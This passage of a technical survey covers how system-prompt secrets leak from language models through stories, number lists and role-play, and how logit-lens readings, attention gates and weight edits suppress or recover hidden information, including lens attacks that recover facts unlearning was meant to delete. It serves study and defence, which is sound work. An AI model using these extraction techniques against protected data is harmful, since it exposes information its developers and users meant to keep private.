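| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 9 | 1 |

None of the stories contained the secret word. Telling the model not to reveal the word also made it harder for readers to identify, for four of the five models tested with and without that instruction. When the prompt said only "Your word is" followed by the word, readers were right 97 to 100% of the time for those four. Adding the instruction lowered accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. For Opus, accuracy was 78% either way.

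Accuracy below 50% is also a leak, because someone who knows that the reader tends to be wrong can reverse its answers. Reversing GPT-5.4's 42% gives only 58%, which is a small leak. The leak is much larger when the prompt tells the model to avoid every theme and image connected with the word, because most models then write stories conspicuously far from the word's meaning. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. Under this stronger instruction, reversing the reader's answers gives 75% for Opus and 91% for GPT-5.4, up from GPT-5.4's 58% under the weaker one. DeepSeek was the exception, with a result close to chance.

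Whether active hiding is an improvement depends on the reader. Across the seven models, the number of stories from which a reader named the exact word fell from 45 to 2 out of 210, so someone with no idea what the secret is will probably learn nothing. A reader who suspects a particular word and knows how the model was told to behave can still test the suspicion, though this is harder than reversing a score after the fact. When Holtzman and West told readers to look for topics the writer seemed to avoid, only Opus (60%) and Grok (70%) did better than chance.

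A secret leaks only when the model has choices about what to write. Short jokes gave results between 46 and 55%, mostly because models tell the same few jokes. Opus told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Sonnet and DeepSeek leaked about as much in longer jokes as in stories, while only Llama leaked in five-paragraph essays. Less distinctive secrets were also harder to detect. When the secrets were randomly sampled nouns such as "pair" and "cheek", results for the four models that had leaked most were between 60 and 70%.

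Holtzman and West could partly redirect the leak by telling the model to focus on a decoy word. For Llama, accuracy on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while readers identified the decoy 71% of the time. Accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for Opus and DeepSeek but did not fall for Sonnet. Holtzman and West take this as behavioural evidence that attention drives the leak. The results fit that explanation, but a decoy also gives the model something else to write about, and they didn't look inside any model to tell the two explanations apart.

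Model size complicates the link between these leaks and the probe results. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak in the two-choice test, while the 70-billion version reached 84%. Ramnauth and Scassellati probed the 8-billion model and easily detected banned concepts inside it, yet its stories gave readers no usable clues. Small open models are the easiest to study with lenses and gates, but they may be the wrong place to look for thematic leaks.

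### When avoiding a number reveals it

Avoidance is easier to measure when the secret is a number, because the chance rate is known exactly. Fairoze and colleagues put a random number in the system prompt of eight commercial models, told them to keep it private, and then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of 20 random two-digit numbers. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. A small language model, fine-tuned on replies with known secrets, then guessed the secret from new replies. It recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing detectable when the secret had four or more digits.

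The explanation they propose is that a model avoids the number it is protecting. They define:

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the secret ÷ chance rate)

For a two-digit secret, the chance rate is 1 in 100, so a model that writes its secret once in every 400 numbers has a suppression of 1 − 0.0025 ÷ 0.01 = 0.75. With enough lists, a reader can identify the secret because it appears less often than other numbers.

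Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leakiest models the correlation was 0.50, but three data points are too few to support a conclusion. Opus suppressed its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

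Changing the prompt within one model gives better evidence. The decoder got 64% of Opus's digits right under a long formal confidentiality policy, but only 5% under a short instruction ("The secret is", the number, then "Keep it private"), compared with 10% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 went from 62% to 17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed near 70% whatever the wording. Fairoze and colleagues trained the decoder only on a third wording, which might explain part of the drop under the short instruction, but not the rise under the long one. Each figure is based on ten secrets, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

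The prompt also contained other numbers of the same length, but the decoder recovered only the protected one and did no better than chance on the rest. This suggests that the instruction to protect a number creates the signal, since a model that simply echoed whatever it had read would probably have leaked the other numbers too. In stories, however, the secret leaked most when there was no secrecy instruction.

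Leakage into ordinary prose is less clear. Recipes, trivia quizzes and conversations showed no detectable trace of a two-digit secret. But when the secret was a single digit and the prompts were real user requests, a decoder identified Opus's secret 61% of the time from the meaning of its replies, even after the researchers had deleted every digit from them. For GPT-5.4, the length of the reply was the best clue. In another test, which used only one user profile, a decoder tried to tell which of the user's stored memories were in Opus's prompt. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 32 percentage points, compared with 6 for a model that looked for memories in the text. In an email about productivity at work, the decoder detected the memory that the user had read two books about adoption, though the email never mentions them.

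### Characters who know too much

The models in these experiments rarely stated the secret outright, but models in role-play often do. Games and simulations commonly give a model the whole scene and ask it to speak as one character, who should know only part of it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Xiao Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that a mirror is in the warehouse. When asked what they said, the character mentions the mirror and the warehouse.

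To rule out lucky guesses, each of the 480 scenes had a twin with a different hidden object and place. Zhang measured the leak as how often replies named their own scene's fact minus how often they named the twin's. Across 11 open models, the leak was 67 percentage points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. When asked about the language barrier, ten of the 11 models correctly stated in at least 87% of scenes that the character couldn't understand. In the scenes where models got this right, the leak was 68 points, no smaller than overall. Adding a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language reduced the leak by 33 points, but six models still leaked between 39 and 69 points.

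Five of six commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, leaked 9 points or less. Four of the five are newer than the models in the story and number experiments, so part of the problem may be disappearing. But the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is one of the two models that gave away every two-digit number, so a model can keep a secret in role-play and still leak in other tasks. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked between 8 and 36 points depending on how the scene stated the limit. With more reasoning, its leakage under the basic language barrier fell from 26 points to 3. Trivial details could also cause leaks. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data.

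Zhang also tried removing the hidden content from the input. A program replaced each event the character couldn't perceive with what the character could observe, such as someone putting something away. The leak fell from 61 points to zero, and characters reported permitted information as often as before. When the system has information in advance about who may know what, gating should be compared with this filter as well as with an instruction. The filter doesn't help when the model needs the secret for its task, such as a password that an assistant must use to log in but must not repeat.

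### Which of these leaks could a lens see?

The logit lens is best suited to a secret that is one common word. The guessing game shows that a lens can surface such a word while the model is hinting at it, and the writing experiments suggest that an unwanted word stays active in later layers. In the violin story, the lens would be useful early, while the model is choosing a setting. By the time the lens shows "bow", the model is about to write it, and a reader will see it anyway. A high rank for "violin" would not mean that the story leaks, since the [PERSON] summaries and the 8-billion-parameter Llama both contained information that didn't visibly affect the text.

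A model that avoided the secret would instead give it a lower probability than usual. A lens reading at the last layer is the model's own prediction, so an investigator could compare the probability of "47" when 47 is the secret with its probability when the secret is another number. A drop from 1% to 0.25% would show up only across many runs. Readings at earlier layers might then show whether the model first raises the number's probability and then lowers it, which would help someone choose what to gate. The comparison only works for someone who already knows the secret and has access to the model's internals. Such access also helps attackers, who have used lens readings to recover facts that developers had tried to delete from a model.

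In role-play, the lens would probably find "mirror" and "warehouse" easily, whether or not the character is allowed to know about them. The words are the same in both cases, and no token in the vocabulary represents the difference in permission. A linear probe trained on permitted and forbidden scenes might do better. Leaks through the length or style of a reply are harder to detect, because a tendency to write slightly longer answers when the secret is 7 doesn't correspond to any word that a lens could rank.

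## Can the logit lens change what a model says?

Researchers have used the logit lens to intervene on models in several ways. Some use the unembedding matrix to edit a model's internal states. Others use lens readings to adjust the output probabilities, choose which weights to edit, or check whether an edit has deleted a fact. Most of this research is about steering, truthfulness or memorised facts, so it is only indirectly relevant to protecting a secret in the prompt.

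### Removing the direction of a word

In the toy model, the row for "violin" is (2, 0), so its direction runs along the first of the two numbers. The middle-layer state is (1.5, 0.5), and removing the part that lies along "violin" leaves (0, 0.5). For a direction u scaled to length one, the operation is:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

The score of "violin" falls from 3 to 0, and the score of "table" stays at 1. But the score of "the" also falls, from 2 to 0.5, because its row, (1, 1), points partly in the same direction as the row for "violin". The more a token's row overlaps with the removed direction, the more its score changes. "Violin" still has a probability of 19%, because its score of 0 isn't far below the other scores of 1 and 0.5.

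Real models can't avoid such overlaps. The largest GPT-2 has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each, and at most 1,600 of those rows could be at right angles to one another. Removing "violin" would probably lower the scores of "cello" and "bow" too. That might reduce a thematic leak, but it would also make the model less likely to mention the bow on a birthday present.

Later layers can also undo the edit. An attention head above the edited layer can copy "violin" from the prompt again, so a low score at a middle layer doesn't guarantee a low score at the final layer.

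### Editing a reading and writing it back

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, made the lens work in both directions. They treat it as an encoder that turns a state into scores, change one of the scores, and use a decoder to turn the result back into a state:

z = W_U h (read the scores)

z → z′ (change one score)

h′ = W_U⁺ z′ (write the scores back)

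W_U⁺, the pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix, maps the requested scores to the state whose scores come closest to them, measured by total squared error. Bhalla and colleagues use a low-rank approximation because the full calculation is numerically unstable.

The decoder can usually only approximate the requested scores, because no state produces most combinations of scores. In the toy model, the score of "the" is always the average of the other two. Suppose an investigator reads scores of 3, 1 and 2 for "violin", "table" and "the", and changes only the first, to 0. No state has scores of 0, 1 and 2. The pseudoinverse returns the state (0.25, 0.75), which has scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 1. The score of "violin" falls by less than the investigator intended, and the other two scores also change.

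Bhalla and colleagues tested raising scores, not lowering them. They set the chosen token's score to α times the highest score in the reading, so any α above 1 made it the highest-scoring token. They tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with ten topics (such as coffee, chess and yoga) and 210 open-ended prompts (such as "What is your favorite dad joke?"). An intervention counted as a success if the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens.

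The logit lens and the tuned lens succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time while keeping the text roughly as coherent as usual. Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering vectors (directions computed from contrasting example texts) generally needed larger edits and damaged the text more. But simply asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of them. (GPT-2 small, which has no instruction tuning, could not take part in that comparison.)

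The gap between an edit that is too weak and one that is too strong can be narrow. In one Gemma example, an edit equal to 60% of the state's length produced a fluent sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica. In another, at 70%, the model named "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as its favourite song, then kept repeating the word. Editing with the logit lens also requires suitable tokens. Bhalla and colleagues picked ten words for religion, including "Christ" and "holy", but had no way to use the lens to make a model answer in French.

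The comparison with prompting is less discouraging for leakage, because prompts are very good at making a model mention yoga but, as the violin story shows, poor at keeping a theme out. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test whether lowering a score removes a topic, and one of their findings suggests that it might not. Their edits through the lens were almost at right angles to their edits with sparse autoencoders, even when both succeeded in bringing up the same topic. If several directions can each lead a model to write about violins, removing the one the lens uses may leave the others in place.

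### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens gives each token a different direction at each layer, the matching row of W_U J_ℓ, which takes into account how later layers usually transform the state. The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* include adding such a direction, removing it, and swapping one concept for another. To swap "violin" and "table", the method finds how much of each direction the state contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state alone:

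c = V⁺ h

h′ = h + V (c′ − c)

V holds the two directions as columns, c holds the two amounts, and c′ holds the same amounts in the opposite order. The toy model has no separate Jacobian, so J_ℓ is the identity and the directions are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Exchanging the amounts, 0.75 and 0.25, gives the state (0.5, 1.5). The score of "the" doesn't change, because its row overlaps equally with both directions.

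| Token | Original score | "Violin" removed | Edited reading written back | "Violin" and "table" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| table | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| the | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

A swap therefore disturbs less of what the two concepts share, but it needs a replacement concept. It resembles the decoy word that Holtzman and West put in their prompts, though the change happens inside the model.

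Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the concepts that the lens reads affect the answer by swapping one concept for another. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6, although neither animal appears in the question. Over 50 such questions, a swap made the expected new answer the top-ranked one in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Results were weaker when they applied the same swap to many different questions about a country, month, animal or number. The swap succeeded in 76 of these 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and worked worst on number words.

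The swaps can also change the text leading up to a word. When Sonnet wrote the second line of a couplet, the lens showed that it planned to end on "fight", and it wrote "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" produced "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. If a secret shapes a story through a plan like this, removing the secret's direction might also remove some of the related imagery.

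In another experiment, however, an edit changed a model's explicit answers but not how it continued a text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal states. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The continuation didn't depend on the direction that determined the explicit answers, so an edit could stop a model from naming "violin" and still leave the strings and the bow in the story.

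The depth of the edit also matters, because removing a concept in the wrong layers could make leakage worse. In one example task, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model needed a concept's lens directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but only in late layers to name it. Removing "violin" too early might therefore disable the model's ability to avoid saying it. This is a single task, but it is a good reason to test an edit at several depths before relying on it.

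Later layers can also rebuild a concept after an edit. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, but this fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens directions at their original values throughout the network. So most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the lens directions. This suggests suppressing a secret's direction at every layer and position instead of removing it once.

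Removing many directions at once harms some of a model's abilities. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers, Sonnet kept its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an unedited Haiku 4.5. Removing one secret is a far smaller edit, but stories presumably depend on the same kind of processing as sonnets, so story quality is the right measure of utility.

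### Suppressing a direction in the output scores

An edit can also come after the model has computed its final scores. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (Zou, 2026) uses this approach against a different kind of leakage, in which a model shows its reasoning after the prompt has told it to give only the answer. Signs of this include special markers around the reasoning and phrases such as "step by step". Zou studied it in models that combine two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one trained on medical text and the other trained to follow instructions.

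The method treats the whole list of vocabulary scores, z, as one long vector and reduces its component along a direction u of length one:

z′ = z − γ(uᵀz)u

Zou found u by comparing the scores when the model was reasoning openly with the scores when it was not, and taking the main direction of difference. Since u has an entry for every token, the edit lowers some scores and raises others, unlike a filter that blocks a few words. The edit multiplies the component along u by 1 − γ, so a γ of 1 removes the component and a higher γ reverses it. At γ = 5, the highest value in the main test, the component is four times its original size and points the opposite way.

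As γ rose, the share of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses that broke the strict ban on reasoning fell from over 80% to under 35%. This model was trained to write out its reasoning, so the result concerns an ordinary reasoning model more than merged adapters. Models without such training changed much less because they had less reasoning to suppress. In a check on 40 examples, leakage also generally fell as γ increased.

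Zou doesn't report the same test with a random direction, so some of the fall might come from disturbing the scores rather than from the choice of u. Zou also doesn't report accuracy for u. A separate experiment did include a random control, but it used a direction derived from correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. At γ = 40, that direction raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 35.6% to 54.6%, compared with 38.6% for the random direction. On MedQA, a medical test, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 37.2%, compared with 32.8% for the random direction. These results show that a well-chosen direction can have a larger effect than a random one. They don't show how suppressing reasoning traces affects accuracy, because that uses a different direction.

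An engineer could try the same formula on a secret by comparing the scores from many stories with and without "violin" in the prompt, then suppressing the direction that separates them. Unlike a filter, this might also lower related words such as "bow" and "strings". But by this stage the model has finished its internal computation for the token, so if the scene is already a concert hall, lowering "violin" and "bow" may just produce "cello".

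### Contrasting early and late predictions

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024 to make models more factual. It compares the final prediction with a logit lens reading from an earlier layer and favours the tokens whose probability has grown. At each step it selects, from a set of candidate layers, the one whose reading differs most from the final prediction. It then scores each token by:

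log (final probability ÷ earlier probability)

The method discards tokens that are far less probable than the most probable one, because a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would otherwise get a high score. Softmax turns the remaining scores into new probabilities.

In the toy model, DoLa without its token-discarding step would raise the final probability of "table" from 72% to 89%, because "table" had only 9% in the middle layer. "Violin", which falls from 67% in the middle layer to 7% at the end, would drop further, to 1%. This looks useful for a secret whose probability is high in earlier layers and then falls. But in GPT-2, the probability of "plasma" rose only in the last few layers, and DoLa would boost a secret that rose that late. It would also boost "bow" if the later layers had moved probability from "violin" to that less obvious word.

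DoLa has had mixed results on factual questions. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. One test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored by how often a model preferred the one true answer. With the best settings for each model, DoLa raised this rate from 26% to 32% for the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. Five models didn't change, and three lost between 2 and 5 points. On FACTOR, a test of news completions, only Llama 7B gained more than one point, and Pythia lost three.

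The original work tested only the first Llama family. It also left out the final softmax when computing its results, an omission that can favour or penalise long answers. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several true answers, this made Llama 7B appear to improve from 41% to 64%, but the corrected improvement is from 41% to 52%.

Da Silva and colleagues blame DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually through the layers. When they tracked right and wrong answers with the logit lens, the probabilities of both stayed low for most of the network and then began to rise at the same layer, so comparing early and late layers did little to separate them. These experiments did not involve secrets, but the same difficulty would arise if the probabilities of "violin" and the harmless alternatives rose together.

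### Recovering facts that an edit was meant to delete

Edits to states and scores work only while someone applies them, and anyone with a copy of the model can leave them out. Deleting memorised information requires changing the weights. Researchers in this area first used the logit lens to attack such deletions. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, so that it would no longer give the answer to a chosen factual question, and then tried to recover the answer. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was among 20 candidates, because an attacker may be able to try several passwords or write to several email addresses.

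One attack collects the top logit lens tokens from several layers. Another collects the tokens whose probabilities rise or fall most between neighbouring layers, since a suppressed answer often appears in the middle of the network and disappears before the end. The third rephrases the question and needs no access to the model's internals. After a standard edit, which trained the model to give a meaningless reply, the lens attacks recovered the answer up to 38% of the time and rephrasing up to 29%. Even a single guess succeeded 18% of the time.

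The facts were public and had single-token answers, such as "Spain". Twenty guesses can cover a fair share of the plausible countries, so some of these successes may be luck. The results still show that a safe output is poor evidence that a fact has been deleted from the model.

Patil and colleagues then used the lens in the edit itself. Their head projection defence penalises the model whenever the answer ranks among the top tokens at chosen layers. Their maximum entropy defence pushes the lens's whole probability distribution at those layers towards uniformity. The table gives the results for ROME, which edits one feed-forward layer. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of answers recovered within 20 guesses. The last shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on questions of the same kind with the same answer.

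| Aim of the edit | Top lens tokens | Largest lens changes | Rephrased question | Damage to related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless reply | 37 | 38 | 29 | 3.8 |
| Make the answer improbable | 22 | 25 | 23 | 8.7 |
| Head projection defence | 4 | 20 | 28 | 6.4 |
| Maximum entropy defence | 2 | 2 | 28 | 6.3 |
| Make it improbable under rephrasings too | 56 | 61 | 29 | 6.2 |

The maximum entropy defence nearly eliminated recovery through the lens, but the model still gave the answer to rephrased questions as often as before. The edit had hidden the fact from the lens only for one wording of the question. Adding paraphrases to the edit helped only if the attacker used exactly the same ones. A more aggressive edit made rephrasing succeed less often, but it also lowered accuracy on related facts by 27.8 points. The defences were also weaker with MEMIT, which spreads the edit over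 several layers. With MEMIT, lens attacks still succeeded against the maximum entropy defence 34 to 40% of the time.

### Editing weights through the vocabulary

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, apply write-back to the weights. They edit what they call neurons, the vectors that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream when it detects a pattern. For each token they want to suppress, they find layers whose feed-forward output ranks it highly. In those layers, they pick neurons that are strongly active on the prompt and that give the token a high score when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. They convert each neuron into vocabulary scores, lower the token's score, and convert the result back into weights with the pseudoinverse. They repeat this with progressively lower scores until the token ranks low enough.

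An attacker needs every token of an email address, so REVS targets only the two rarest. The tests used email addresses and web links that Llama 3 8B had memorised in its original training, as well as fake social security numbers that the researchers had trained it to memorise. They scored suppression as the rank of the better hidden of the two targeted tokens, capped at 100. They also measured how many untargeted items the model could still recite exactly.

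| Memorised data | REVS: suppression | REVS: other items kept (%) | Constrained fine-tuning: suppression | Constrained fine-tuning: other items kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 99 | 82 | 64 | 24 |
| Email addresses | 60 | 66 | 53 | 49 |
| Web links | 78 | 31 | 59 | 19 |

REVS had the best balance of the methods tested, but it came close to a clean deletion only with the invented numbers. With real email addresses, the model also lost a third of those it was supposed to keep, which shows that the edit affected much more than its targets. The two defences from Patil and colleagues kept only about 20% of the other addresses, but Patil and colleagues had deleted one fact at a time, whereas the email test involved deleting 50.

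General ability changed little. MMLU scores moved by less than half a point, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 47.8% to 44.2% after the deletion of social security numbers. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this drop to the numerical targets. This is the same problem as with "the" in the toy model, because a model needs digits for arithmetic as well as for writing a secret number.

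Ashuach and colleagues also tested stricter lens attacks, which search every layer and include the lowest-ranked tokens as well as the highest. An edit that pushes a token to the very bottom exposes it as clearly as ranking it first would, just as Opus's avoidance of its number revealed it. REVS resisted these attacks best overall, though it came a close second on email addresses in Llama 3. They did not try linear probes, which might detect information that no longer shows up in the vocabulary scores.

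### Choosing where to edit and checking the result

More recent work uses the lens to choose how deep to edit. For each item to be forgotten, *TULIP* (2026) finds the earliest layer from which the target stays the top lens token through the final layer. It computes the unlearning loss at this boundary, so training changes only the layers up to it. The aim is to alter the layers that form the answer rather than those that pass it on. But a layer that forms one answer may pass on another that formed earlier, so editing it can damage unrelated predictions. The boundary can also be wrong if the lens is inaccurate.

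*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the logit lens to check whether edits had removed facts from a model, and found that the result depended heavily on the depth of the edit. After edits at layer 30, the lens recovered the facts about as well as before. Recovery fell to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi after edits at layers 9 and 16. The Hindi figure for facts the model was meant to keep barely moved (29.6% against 30.1%). Edits at shallower layers damaged the model's ability to represent other facts in languages besides the one used for the edit.

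Many unlearning methods may act too late in the network to remove knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning and found them almost identical through the first two-thirds of the layers. They diverged only near the output, which suggests that the model had stopped expressing the knowledge but had not lost it. However, the comparison used cosine similarity, which can miss a small but important deletion. Removing a component that makes up 6% of a vector's squared length leaves a similarity of 0.97, and Gurnee and colleagues found that a component of about this size can carry most of a concept's effect on what a model reports.

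A low lens reading is ambiguous too. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) points out that unlearning can change how the residual stream represents information without removing the association, and the ordinary logit lens may then be unable to read it. The near-zero figures at layers 9 and 16 could partly reflect this. The paper proposes auditing with the Jacobian lens, which should help when the information has changed form. It may help less when unlearning has altered the later layers so that they no longer use the information, because the Jacobian measures what those layers pass on. In that case, a linear probe on the earlier layers could still find the fact.

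## How does attention gating suppress a component?

Attention gating limits the amount of information that attention heads move from one position to another, whereas editing a state or a weight removes information already in the model.

### Where a gate can act

At the current position, one head carries out four steps:

s_j = q · k_j ÷ √d (score each position)

a_j = exp(s_j) ÷ Σ exp(s_i) (turn the scores into weights)

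z = Σ a_j v_j (mix the values)

output = W_O z (add the result to the residual stream)

Here q is the current position's query, k_j and v_j are the key and value at position j, d is the number of entries in a key, and W_O is the head's output matrix.

A key gate acts between the first two steps. It adds a number u to the scores of chosen tokens:

s′_j = s_j + u

The second step exponentiates the scores, so adding u to a token's score multiplies its unnormalised weight by e^u. A u of 0 changes nothing, a negative u suppresses the token, and a u of −∞ removes it. Models already use −∞ to stop positions from attending to later ones. Shilov and colleagues write u as log σ(g), where the sigmoid function σ turns any number g into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier is then σ(g), so training can adjust g freely without producing a negative weight.

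The second step also cancels any amount added to every score. Lowering the score of "violin" by 2 therefore has the same effect as raising every other token's score by 2, and a gate has no effect on a head that can see only gated tokens. In the gated layer, a key gate does not change the queries, keys or values, and the attention weights of the ungated tokens stay in the same proportions to one another.

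A head gate acts after the third step:

z′ = g z

The gate acts after the head has computed its attention weights, so the head still attends to the same tokens in the same proportions, but the gate scales down its entire output. This does not affect other heads in the layer.

A module bypass drops the outputs of all the heads in a layer:

new vector = old vector + feed-forward output

Bypassing a layer's attention leaves each position with only the information it already holds, including anything about the secret that lower layers brought in. In most transformers, the feed-forward layer takes the attention output as part of its input, so the bypass also changes what the feed-forward layer computes. GPT-J is an exception because its attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) uses a narrower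 version, called sublayer knockout, to cancel the attention output at a single position for ten consecutive layers.

### The same head under three gates

Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to "violin", 0.3 to the full stop after it and 0.2 to the word "story" later in the prompt. A key gate on "violin" with u = −2 multiplies its unnormalised weight by e^−2, about 0.135, which reduces 0.5 to 0.068. The three numbers now sum to 0.568, and dividing each by this total gives the new weights. The table shows how much of each token's value reaches the head's output.

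| Gate | "violin" | Full stop | "story" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Key gate, u = −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Head gate, g = 0.135 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Module bypass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head gate lets through less of the secret than the key gate, but it also removes 86% of everything else the head was copying. The key gate keeps the head at full strength and makes it copy 1.76 times as much from the other two tokens. Both gates do some harm. If the head also helps the model keep track of the request for a story, the head gate weakens that help, while the key gate amplifies whatever the head copies from the full stop.

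How far a key gate reduces attention depends on where it starts. If p is the secret's original share, the new share is:

p′ = p e^u ÷ (1 − p + p e^u)

With u = −2, an attention share of 0.1 falls to 0.015, but a share of 0.99 falls only to 0.93. So a moderate gate has little effect on a head that attends almost entirely to the secret, which is probably the head an engineer most wants to suppress. Reducing its share from 0.99 to 0.05 requires a u of about −7.5, compared with −2.9 for a head that starts at 0.5.

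The attention that a key gate frees may also go to the first token of the text, which usually carries little information but receives much of the attention in many heads. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation: a head's attention weights must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In a head that favors the first token, most of the attention taken from "violin" would move there. The head would then write little information, much as it would under a head gate.

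### Fixed, learned and input-dependent gates

The simplest gate is a constant set by hand. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several similar rules. Its own method adds one fixed number to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head. An older method, PASTA, lowers the scores of all the other tokens, but only in selected heads. Only differences between scores matter, so the two methods have the same effect within a head and differ in which heads they change. Both increase attention to a chosen passage, and reversing the sign would reduce attention to a secret.

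Training can also choose the constants. Shilov and colleagues divide tokens into three classes: trusted, untrusted and template (the markers that structure a chat). They give each head a table of nine numbers, one for each ordered pair of classes, so the gate between two tokens depends only on their classes. Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 of these numbers, and training changes nothing else in the model. An engineer could add a class for secrets, but software would have to mark the secret's tokens, and the gate would treat all tokens with that mark alike.

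Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, instead learn head gates and then round them. They typically use fewer than 50 examples to score a model's heads, such as the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, and then switch off roughly six to eight for every later input. They aim to reduce overconfident wrong answers, and they report better-calibrated confidence with accuracy preserved on five multiple-choice tests. The result suggests that switching off a few heads can change a specific behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effect on stories, where damage is harder to see than in a choice between four options.

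An input-dependent gate computes its strength afresh each time. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) sets a minimum share of attention for a passage and, wherever a head falls short, adds the logarithm of the target share divided by the current one. A head already at the target gets no change. This rule undershoots, because the weights still have to add up to one: a passage with a share of 0.1 and a target of 0.3 ends up at 0.25. The bias that reaches a target share t exactly is:

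u = log [t (1 − p) ÷ (p (1 − t))]

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), which tries to stop models from giving in to a user's insistence, also computes a bias from the current share of attention when it strengthens attention to evidence in the prompt. The same formula can reduce attention. A gate that used it to hold "violin" to 5% of attention in every head would apply the strongest negative bias to the heads that attend to it most, so it would work even on the head that starts at 0.99. But the gate needs the original attention weights before it can correct them, and it reduces attention to the secret even where the model has a legitimate use for it.

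Some models have a different kind of gate, built into the architecture and trained with the rest of the model. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a number or vector computed from the current input. This cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, nearly eliminated sudden jumps in the training loss and raised scores on RULER, a test of long inputs, by more than ten points. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that such a gate lets a head do almost nothing without sending its attention to a useless token. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) describes the counterpart of a key gate, a learned score for each token that raises or lowers attention to it from all positions. According to Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms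 Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 has output gates in its 24 global attention layers, though their own models of about one million parameters did not reproduce the effect on the first token. These gates help with stability and long context, but their training doesn't reward them for closing on a secret, so having them doesn't in itself make a model safer.

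### Zero and mean ablation

Setting a head's gate to 0 is a zero ablation, which can remove much more than the secret. In the toy model, where the unembedding row for "violin" is (2, 0), suppose a head writes (4.5, 1) when the secret is "violin" and (4, 1) on average over many other prompts. Removing the whole output lowers the logit for "violin" by 9. Only 1 of those 9 points is specific to this prompt, and the other 8 come from the head's average output, a constant that the later layers adapted to during training.

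Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, here (4, 1), and lowers the logit by 1. A partial version mixes the two:

z′ = g z + (1 − g) z̄

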